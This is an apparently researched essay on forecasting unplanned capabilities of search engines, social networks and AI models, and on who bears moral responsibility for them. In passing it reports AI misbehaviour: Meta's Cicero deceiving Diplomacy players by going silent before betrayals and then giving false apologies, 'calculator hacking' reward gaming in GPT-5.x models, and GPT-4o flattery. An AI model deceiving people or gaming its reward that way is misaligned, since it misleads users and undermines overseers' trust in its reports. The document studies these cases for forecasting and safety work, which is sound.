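Suppose a baker and a butcher each start with one unit of knowledge of their own trade, and gain one more unit from each of three contacts:

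| Their three contacts | Baker knows (bread, meat, drink) | Butcher knows | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baker, a butcher and a brewer | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.83 |
| Two from their own trade, one from the other's | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.60 |
| Three from their own trade | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 0 |

In the paper's example of twelve people of three types, average similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.27 when people could reach anyone and chose contacts of their own type. Giving people more contacts did not bring the groups together if they used the extra ones to reach more people like themselves.

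Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson modelled how the internet could fragment society, but did not predict that it would. In their model, fragmentation occurs only if people want narrower company than their neighbourhood provides. If they want variety, the internet has the opposite effect. The model cannot establish which they want.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought many people would choose a narrow range of news and opinion. He made the argument in his 2001 book *Republic.com* and, more briefly, in *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001). Newspapers and the evening news show people stories they would not have picked, while new services let them order a "Daily Me" containing only what they like. Sunstein also drew on group polarization, a finding from psychology that like-minded people who discuss an issue tend to end up with more extreme views. They mostly hear arguments for the side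 they already favour, and they want the others to think well of them. Nagel, in *Information Cocoons*, described the feared result as a fragmentation so pervasive that the public sphere would cease to exist.

Some early critics disputed the facts. Nieman Reports' *Dangers Lie Beneath the Promise of the Internet* pointed out that the most visited news sites belonged to general-audience organizations such as CNN and *The New York Times*. Garfinkel denied that the internet had caused the fragmentation and called the internet the best hope for managing information overload, which search engines did turn out to handle well.

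Sunstein was right that personalized news would become normal, but mostly wrong about who would personalize it. Of the seven services he listed, only the television recorder TiVo learned people's tastes and made suggestions. The others relied on users to say what they wanted. Most later feeds work more like TiVo, and they do not necessarily show people what they would have asked for. X's algorithm, for example, showed people accounts they had not chosen to follow.

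In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser updated the argument in *The Filter Bubble*, blaming algorithms. He described two friends who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico; one got news of the spill and the other got investment advice. The strong version of his claim, that software seals most people off from opposing views, has not held up. Studies of Google's results and YouTube's recommendations have found little sign of it. As part of the 2020 Meta experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that the median Facebook user got about half of what they saw from like-minded sources, but still got about 15% from opposing ones.

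| Warning | What held up | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1971 | Attention is scarce, and people need filters | Companies built filters that take up more of people's time |
| Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1996 | Scattered people with a shared interest found each other | The model could not say how narrow people's tastes were |
| Brin and Page, 1998 | Advertising paid for search and created conflicts of interest | Google kept paid results separate, and no academic rival emerged |
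| Introna and Nissenbaum, 2000 | Competition among search engines was weak | The decline into mass taste remains unproven |
| Sunstein, 2001 | Personalized news became normal | Software did most of the choosing, and few people live in sealed groups |

### What surprised an expert

In *What has surprised me in computer technology* (2022), the computer scientist Ernest Davis lists developments that he did not see coming. He recalls confidently telling his wife in about 1984 that they would not live to see anything like YouTube or Netflix. He had vastly underestimated how much data networks would be able to carry. In 1995 a colleague showed him Infoseek, an early search engine, and he was amazed that searching the web was feasible. He also did not expect programs that learn from large collections of text to beat programs that reason with symbols.

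As late as 2019, Davis was still telling people that language models were no threat to the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to, usually by using common sense. That May, a researcher emailed him to say that a system built by the researcher's team had scored 75% on the test.

Some of the surprises had little to do with technology. Davis had not expected so many people to put so much effort into making web pages, videos and encyclopedia articles for strangers. Those people also produced much of the by-product data that gave search engines and language models their abilities. Someone in 1990 who understood the algorithms perfectly would still have missed these abilities unless they also predicted that the public would supply the data.

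Davis was also too optimistic about some things. He is surprised that computer security is still so poor and that AI has taught us so little about language and scientific reasoning.

### Incentives, scale and combination

The better forecasts were about incentives. Simon asked who bears the burden of information, and Brin and Page asked who pays for search. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson noted that when people keep to their own group, others miss ideas as a result, and the people who kept to their group do not bear the full loss. These arguments did not depend on how future software would work, which may be why they lasted. Davis's failed forecasts were about what machines could do, and changes in hardware or method overturned them.

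But reasoning from incentives can mislead forecasters too. Granka reasoned that competition would force search companies to provide good results because users notice poor ones. She acknowledged that starting a search engine was expensive, but gave this too little weight. Five famous warnings are also a small sample, and people remember them partly because later events made them look right.

The forecasters were worse at judging scale. Brin and Page designed Google for 100 million pages, while Granka puts the web of 2008 at a trillion documents, 10,000 times as many. In a second appendix, they looked further ahead and imagined indexing everything that 250 million Americans write in a year, about 850 terabytes at 10 kilobytes a day each. If indexing one terabyte was affordable in 1998 and computing power doubled every 18 months, ten doublings would bring the whole task within a small company's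 budget after 15 years. They saw "amazing possibilities" but did not discuss what such an index would reveal about the people who wrote the text.

Change also came faster than the warnings suggested. Facebook did not exist when Sunstein wrote, but eleven years later it was choosing which posts a billion people saw.

The most serious omission was the combination of data. None of the five arguments depends on the idea that many harmless records, such as Likes or searches, can together reveal someone's sexual orientation or illness. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson came closest when they wrote that others might filter information for people without their knowledge, and tailor advertisements down to the choice of words. Privacy scholars were ahead on this point. In 1988 the information-systems researcher Roger Clarke wrote about "dataveillance", the monitoring of people through their records, and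 described how organizations matched files from separate sources. By 1999 researchers were also proposing ethical rules for software designed to persuade. This specialist work further weakens the claim that nobody saw these abilities coming.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a good warning may come when nobody can use it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't yet see its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

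The Like button fits the first half of the dilemma. Facebook could easily have altered it before the launch, but the known arguments about it did not concern privacy. Search advertising fits much less well. Brin and Page described the conflict of interest while Google was still a university prototype. They could have avoided it then without rebuilding anything, though they would have needed another source of money.

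A company can change a formula quickly, as YouTube did when it switched to watch time, but undoing what has accumulated is much harder. People who turned off X's algorithm kept the accounts they had followed, and AOL could not recall the search logs that others had copied. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson anticipated this when they wrote that fragmentation, once achieved, "can be difficult to reverse".

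Some cases fall outside the dilemma because people could see the effect and change it, but left it alone. More foresight would not have helped much at Facebook or Strava. Facebook's data scientists had linked reshared posts to misinformation, but Zuckerberg still resisted giving reshares less weight everywhere because doing so would have reduced interactions. Strava's map exposed military bases in 2018, and soldiers were still revealing their locations on the app in 2026.

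In Collingridge's defence, even with Brin and Page's early warning, nobody in 1998 could have been sure that their concern would matter more than dozens of others. Acting on a partly correct forecast can also lead to the wrong remedy. Sunstein considered requiring partisan websites to link to opposing views, which would have done nothing about the ranking formulas that came later. Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and favouring technologies that people can still correct after finding a mistake.

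### Hindsight

Anyone who grades old forecasts already knows what happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known it. This hindsight bias makes old warnings look clearer than they were and the people who ignored them look more foolish.

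Hindsight also affects which passages people quote. Shubik's remark about mobs at consoles stands out because mobs of that kind later formed. Caulfield, unusually, also mentions what aged badly in the same session. Simon used an example about the pesticide DDT that is now painful to read, and the political scientist Karl Deutsch treated population growth as a more pressing problem than climate change because climate science was still murky. A reader in 1971 could not have known which of these remarks would look wise.

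Memory is no more reliable. Davis wrote his list because friends had claimed that the AI of 2022 would have flabbergasted people in 1980 or 1990. When he disagreed, he was told that he was a victim of hindsight, and he admits there may be some truth in that. No one can check his claim about how he would have reacted, though his wife remembers the 1984 prediction.

Forecasts with a number or a deadline are easier to grade fairly, but few of the early ones had either. Davis's forecast about video failed within his lifetime. Brin and Page's 15-year forecast ran to 2013, when 850 terabytes of disk storage cost tens of thousands of dollars, so they were about right, at least on storage.

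## Can the unplanned capabilities of AI be forecast?

AI researchers have far more quantitative data than Herbert Simon or Cass Sunstein had. They use it to forecast three separate things: how fast known abilities will improve, which new abilities will appear, and what people will do with them. The distinction matters because a system can become dangerous without improving. Strava's heatmap did not change between its release in November 2017 and January 2018, when people noticed that it revealed military bases, so nobody could have foreseen the problem by tracking improvements to the heatmap.

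### How fast known abilities improve

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, the average penalty a model receives for each word it predicts. Loss fell along a smooth curve as training used more computing:

L(C) = (C0 / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computing and C0 is a constant the researchers fitted to their data. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the loss by 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. OpenAI later used one to predict GPT-4's loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

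A scaling law forecasts a model's loss, which is a measure of its error in predicting text. A company that expects a loss of 2.38 still doesn't know whether the model will be able to translate French or find a flaw in a browser.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures abilities more directly. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt most of the tasks in a collection of over a hundred, mainly in software, to establish how long each one takes a human. METR then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

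P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a skilled person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which its chance of success is 50%. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

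*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

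The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from there would have given a forecast of about seven hours for November 2026, while a four-month doubling time would have given 32 hours. Steady doubling was a good guess, but the choice of doubling time changed the forecast by a factor of more than four.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a more careful prediction, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. A few weeks later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, though the comparison is loose because METR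 had changed its tasks in the meantime. She had reasons to revise besides the Opus 4.6 estimate, such as AI agents that had written a C compiler. But that estimate had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were still hard enough to tell strong models apart.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple is also not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes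 to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes more generally that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat.

Time horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data of this kind with popular extrapolations. He calculates that the extrapolations had the best models handling 26.7-hour tasks at 80% reliability by September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. He overstates the contrast with METR, because METR's own figure of 27 hours came later and was for 50% reliability.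 The 80% standard may also be unfair to the models. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over at every length are impossible as stated, no model can meet it.

Other evidence supports Naam's, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Performance on real work is improving too, as OpenAI's 46% was up from 23% in March. A forecaster can extend that trend as well, but shouldn't expect to infer the level of one trend from the other.

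### Which new abilities will appear

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, as *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts. On these tasks, models scored at chance level up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. The same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities might also appear this way, without any sign of them in smaller models.

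Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jump can come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p^10:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
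| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, a model in either of the first two rows would most likely get nothing right and appear to have no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic, where much of the apparent jump disappeared once they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that loss tends to follow a smooth, predictable curve even when scores jump like this.

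The jump in capability is real for anyone who needs every step of a task to succeed, although some readers concluded that emergence was an illusion. A computer attack, for example, works only if every step in the chain works. Claude Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per step if the steps were independent. At 90% per step, it would have finished about one attempt in 30.

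The reply gives forecasters a better measure, the share of steps a model gets right. If smaller models get 70% and then 80% of the steps right, a forecaster could reasonably expect about 90% from the next one, and so a pass rate of about 35% on a ten-step task. But a small error in the per-step forecast produces a larger error in the predicted pass rate. If the next model gets 88% or 92% of the steps right, its pass rate will be 28% or 43%.

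Some changes remain sudden whichever metric researchers use. For example, language models acquire "induction heads", a mechanism for continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, during a short period early in training that is visible as a bump in the loss. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that researchers can forecast emergence within individual training runs, with a calibrated range. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and measured how soon the ability appeared. From this they could predict whether ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing would have it.

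GPT-4's performance was easier to forecast on some tasks than on others. OpenAI predicted how well it would do on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth as much computing. But on a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds or its outcome, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

All of these methods start with an ability that somebody has named. Nobody at OpenAI had built a test for flattery before the GPT-4o update, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

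### Behaviour too rare for ordinary tests

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to extrapolate from small tests part of the way to that scale. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even a request that it refuses every time in testing may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers estimated this chance for each request and compared the most dangerous requests with one another.

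They found that the logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by a regular factor as the number of requests grows. In an invented example where it halves with every tenfold increase, the figures would be:

| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer from the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3 |

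A developer who tried each of 1,000 requests once would probably see no harmful answer. If the developer instead measured each request's chance of producing a harmful answer, they could extend the table downward and predict that a release with 100 times as many requests will include a request that produces one about a third of the time.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the most dangerous request were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This difference matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The calculation relies on the ten most dangerous requests in the test, so an unlucky sample can make the forecast inaccurate. It also assumes that the public will send the same kinds of requests as the testers.

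OpenAI tackled that last problem by testing models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases.

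The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its behaviour after release, although they had improved the method since the model's launch. Across releases, when the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, they scored 92%, against 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. They predicted the rates themselves no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. The method was most useful when behaviour had changed.

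The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward without doing the task as intended. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as many. The error came mainly from the simulation's poor imitation of the model's tools, which engineers can probably improve.

This work does more than the others to find behaviour that nobody has named. An automated audit searches the simulated replies for new kinds of misconduct, and Williams and colleagues show that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. However, an audit can find a behaviour only if the sample contains an example. If something happens once in a million replies, a sample of 100,000 will miss it about 90% of the time, while a billion replies will include about a thousand cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails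 in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes the same limit and lists several recent attempts to get around it.

### What people will do with them

Replaying old conversations with a new model shows how it will answer the questions people asked the old one. This worked well enough for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the tools had been imitated perfectly, changes in what users asked would have put the worst prediction off by a factor of only about 2.5. But GPT-5.4 came out within months of other models much like it. Old conversations can't include uses that people will invent only after they learn what a new model can do.

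Testing the model harder doesn't solve the forecasting problem, because the outcome depends largely on factors outside the model, such as price. Suppose a model can carry out a certain fraud in 1% of attempts, and each success is worth $200 to a criminal. If an attempt costs $10, a success costs $1,000 on average and the fraud loses money. If the price of an attempt falls to ten cents, a success costs $10 and the fraud is profitable, even though the model still scores 1% on a test of fraud.

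A system's capabilities can also depend on data that other people hold. AOL could have examined its search logs for weeks without finding Thelma Arnold's name, because reporters identified her using information from outside the logs. People also change their behavior once they understand a system. Site owners began trading and selling links because Google counted them, so a test of PageRank on the web of 1997 could not have included those links.

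Developers can at least look for unplanned uses systematically, but few seem to. *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools* (Pang and Reinecke, 2023) reports that none of the 20 computer science researchers interviewed routinely used existing methods for anticipating consequences, though many technologists say they want to. In one such method, designers list everyone a product affects, including people who never use it, and work out the harms to each. A Strava designer who had done this might have thought of people who didn't run but worked with soldiers who did.

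Pang and Reinecke suggest giving developers a well-organized collection of past incidents, such as when accessibility features in operating systems also gave attackers a way in. In brainstorming experiments, varied examples helped people come up with more ideas. The proposal still needs a trial in which developers make predictions with and without the collection, because having more ideas may not lead to better forecasts.

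### Do the historical cases form a reference class?

Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of comparable past cases from which they estimate an initial probability. If 2% of similar systems gained a powerful unplanned capability, 2% is a sensible first guess for the next one. Forecasters can't get that figure from search engines, recommender systems and social networks, because people chose to study these systems after they had become powerful.

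A trait shared by most systems that became powerful unexpectedly can still be a poor predictor of which systems will. Suppose, as an invented example, that companies built 1,000 information systems and 10 became powerful in ways nobody had planned. Nine of those 10 had rich by-product data, but so did 450 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 459 systems with such data, about 2%, became powerful in unplanned ways.

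| | Became powerful | Did not | Total | Share that became powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich by-product data | 9 | 450 | 459 | 2.0% |
| Little by-product data | 1 | 540 | 541 | 0.2% |

Only 9 of the 459 systems with rich data became powerful, or about 2%. A historian who studies only the 10 successes may put the rate at 90%, because nine of them had rich data. Systems with rich data are still about 11 times as likely to become powerful as those without it, so rich data helps in deciding which systems to examine first, though it is a very poor predictor of what any one of them will become.

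The answer also depends on what the forecaster counts. Friendster lost to Facebook and would go in the "did not" column. But researchers later showed that its public pages could reveal something about the sexual orientation of people who had not disclosed it, so Friendster had an unplanned capability even though it never became powerful. If many of the 450 are like Friendster, unplanned capabilities are common but rarely have large consequences.

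Even as a list of successes, the three familiar cases provide less evidence than they seem to, because they come from the same two decades, most of the companies relied on advertising for revenue, and the companies borrowed each other's methods. A better reference class would start from a list drawn up without knowledge of the outcomes, such as every web service with a million users in 2005, and trace what became of each. For AI, the natural list is every model release, including the failures and the unremarkable ones.

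### What a catalogue of surprises can prove

The largest recent collection of AI surprises, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is also a list of successes. It contains 26 anecdotes that represent the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen of the anecdotes are new accounts from the scientists themselves. The collection mostly leaves out tests that researchers staged to provoke bad behaviour and concentrates on surprises that came up during other work, so it is more relevant to unplanned capabilities than many of the better-known stories.

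In 2022, Meta built Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate before they move. Its builders trained it not to send messages that misstated its plans, and added a filter that blocked messages likely to hurt its position. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, Cicero went silent when it was about to betray someone, because every honest message would have hurt its position and the filter blocked them all. Afterwards it often apologized for not having seen the other player's message in time, and people tended to forgive it. It probably wrote this because human players do so after a silence.

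A single reliable story like this is enough to show that something is possible. It also shows a mechanism, since two sensible rules together produced a deception that neither would have produced alone. Dharna and colleagues use other cases in the same way to argue against the claim that trained programs can only recombine what people already do. For example, the poker program Libratus made enormous bets that experts associated with bad players, yet it beat the experts and changed how professionals play.

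The paper goes too far when it says the anecdotes show that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". It may well be, but 26 cases can't show this without a count of the projects in which nothing surprising happened. Thousands of research groups train models every year, and they rarely write up a program just because it did what they expected.

Whether a capability is surprising also depends on what the observer already knows. In one of the anecdotes, a program playing a repeated game in 2022 discovered how to extort points from its opponent, which its researchers had not expected. Game theorists had published the strategy ten years earlier, so someone who knew that work might have thought to look for it.

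Researchers could turn such collections into rates of surprise by writing down what they expect before each training run and then counting the results they didn't expect. OpenAI took a step in this direction with GPT-5.4 by registering a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT in more than about 0.003% of cases. Such a prediction can be tested even though it covers behaviour nobody has named.

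### Four warning signs, and how to test them

The historical cases suggest four things to look for: by-product data, a proxy objective, users who act as parts of the system, and easy reuse by outsiders. These are hypotheses, since the cases were all successes, but each can be made precise enough to check on new systems.

Almost every online service now keeps records of what its users do, so the presence of such by-product data doesn't distinguish one service from another. How much the records reveal does vary, and a company could test this before a launch. It could ask volunteers for facts that the product doesn't need, such as their age, illnesses and politics, and see how well an analyst can predict them from the records alone. Kosinski and colleagues ran essentially this test on Facebook's Likes, four years after the button appeared.

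A proxy objective can be checked by having people judge a sample of results slowly and carefully, then comparing their ranking with the system's. The sample should come from the top of the system's ranking, because the two rankings can agree on average and still differ on the few items that users see. The judgements also have to be independent of the training signal, and in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update they were only partly independent.

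When users are part of the system, the test has to include them. A company can release the system to a small group, let it learn from them for some weeks, and then compare it with a copy that did not learn from users. Any difference in their capabilities came from the users. The comparison should also cover changes that engineers choose by watching users' responses. Krueger and colleagues found that this process can act as a hidden second round of training.

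Cheap reuse is the easiest to measure, in hours and dollars. Two teams of outsiders could each spend a week looking for uses that the builders had not listed. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many uses both missed. If one team finds 20 uses, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists, then the second team found a quarter of the first team's uses. If it also found a quarter of all uses, there are about 60, and the teams have found only 30 of them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The true number of uses is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large.

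To test whether the signs predict anything, researchers would have to score many systems at launch, seal the scores, and have judges who haven't seen them record what happened over the following years. At the rates in the invented example, even 200 systems, half of them with rich data, would include only about two that became powerful, which is far too few to learn from. Counting every documented unplanned capability, however minor, would give the researchers more cases.

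## Who is morally responsible for a capability nobody planned?

When a system turns out to have an ability that nobody planned, its builders can defend themselves with a simple argument:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it.
2. Nobody knew that the system would gain this ability.
3. Nobody controlled the whole system of users, data and software that produced it.
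4. So nobody is responsible.

Most philosophers accept something like the first premise. Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, calls its two parts the epistemic condition (knowledge) and the control condition. Since a person must meet both to deserve praise or blame, builders escape blame if either of the next two premises is true. The argument concerns only moral blame. Courts apply other tests, and a company can owe money or an explanation without deserving blame.

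### Did nobody know?

In 1999 Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed ethical rules for software designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, judge a designer by whether an outcome was intended, whether it was reasonably predictable and whether it was ethical:

| Outcome | If ethical, the designer is | If unethical, the designer is |
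|---|---|---|
| Intended | Praiseworthy | At fault |
| Unintended but reasonably predictable | Not responsible | At fault |
| Unintended and not reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Not responsible |

Suppose you persuade a stranger to eat more fruit, and the stranger dies of an allergic reaction to a kumquat. Few people have this allergy, so you are not responsible. If the allergy were common, you would be, even if you had never thought of it. Designers are therefore responsible for what they could reasonably have predicted, which may be much more than they did predict. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander add that reasonable prediction requires a lot of user testing.

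The rule was written for products designed to persuade, which the first search engines and social networks were not. But the kumquat example doesn't depend on the maker's purpose, so the rule extends easily to other products. Deciding what counts as predictable is harder, because it depends on how we describe the outcome. Nobody at Facebook in 2009 could have predicted that Liking "Curly Fries" would be a sign of intelligence. But it was much easier to predict that a long list of someone's tastes might reveal private facts, since privacy scholars had been writing about combining records for two decades and reporters had identified an AOL customer from her searches in 2006.

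The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues for the broader description in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). In his example, an oil executive need not have foreseen that a particular drilling crew would skip a particular procedure. If the company rewards crews for finishing quickly, the executive should know that some will probably cut corners on safety. By this standard, Facebook had reason to at least check what Likes revealed. To avoid hindsight bias, a critic should rely on evidence from the time, such as what specialists had published and what had already gone wrong at other companies.

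Thompson also holds that ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. Suppose a doctor stops reading medical journals and prescribes a treatment that others now know to be dangerous. Smith (1983) distinguishes three views, on which the doctor's ignorance excuses the harm fully, partly or not at all. Even someone who fully excuses the harm can still blame the doctor for no longer reading the journals. Similarly, a builder who never looked for side effects may be to blame for not looking, whether or not we also blame them for the harm.

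It is less clear how hard builders should look for side effects. The computer scientists whom Pang and Reinecke interviewed did not routinely do so. That partly excuses a researcher with a prototype who followed common practice, but it is a poor excuse for a company with a billion users, which could do far more harm and has the money to check.

### Did nobody control the whole?

Thompson (1980) had addressed the third premise decades earlier in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calling it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to government decisions in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. She described three other barriers to accountability, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount: developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer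 as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

Facebook's managers chose the goal of more conversation on the feed, its engineers turned that goal into a points system, publishers wrote angrier posts, and users argued in the comments. Each group could say that its own part was harmless or that the others had done the damage.

Thompson thinks we can get further than this if we describe the outcome more precisely. No one person at Facebook caused political hostility, but somebody decided that a substantial comment should count 30 times as much as a like, whatever its tone. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. If that excuse worked for one person, it would work for all the others, and nobody would be responsible for anything that several people were willing to do. AI companies can make this excuse whenever their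 rivals are close behind. A rival's progress may affect whether withholding a model does any good, but a company that releases one is still responsible for releasing it.

Thompson admits that this approach has a limit, because the harm may be much larger than all the mistakes we can blame on individuals. His solution is to appoint people in advance to watch for flaws in how an organization works and get them fixed. If they neglect that job, the blame is clearly theirs. These overseers need independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people tend to learn how an organization really works by making friends in it. Facebook's data scientists, for example, knew a lot about the feed but couldn't change its formula on their own authority.

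### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to identify who is responsible. Some philosophers worry that when a machine learns, no one may be responsible for what it does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with how we treat ordinary products. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users have control over a product because they know how it will behave, either from instructions or, in the case of candles, from common knowledge.

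A machine that keeps learning after its sale has no such fixed list of behaviours. Matthias imagines an elevator that adjusts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that we must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can justly be blamed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, noting that no developer, deployer, user or third party has complete control over what an agent does.

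But Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers, which suggests a way to assign responsibility. Selling a product is an ordinary human choice, and a company can make it responsibly without predicting each failure. OpenAI, for example, measured one kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 at 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies. At that rate, a company can expect about 350,000 cases in a billion replies, though it can't predict any one of them. Statistics can't guarantee against a particular error, as Matthias objects, but someone deciding whether to release a product mainly needs to know how many errors to expect and how bad they will be.

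Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that when no human seems to be to blame for what a machine did, either it was an accident and no blame is missing, or someone is indirectly to blame, like a drunk person who can't control what he does now but could have stayed sober. For machines, the candidates are the people who designed, built or regulated them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a "control gap", where a machine acts on its own but can't respond to moral reasons as it should, or even behave as if it could. Engineers and regulators can do something about a control gap, unlike a shortage of blame, for instance through human oversight or safer design.

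Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that too many people are responsible, rather than too few. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we would be appalled if he said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes the victims an answer, even if they did everything right. With a self-driving car, this could include engineers, testers, regulators and the owner. Adding more people doesn't reduce what each of them owes, because responsibility is not a fixed amount divided among them.

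These replies shrink the gap but don't quite close it. If a careful company releases a well-tested system and it causes harm that nobody could have expected, nobody deserves blame. That seems right, and it matches the bottom row of the 1999 table. Under Kiener's proposal, the victims would get an explanation and perhaps an apology, but no money to cover their losses.

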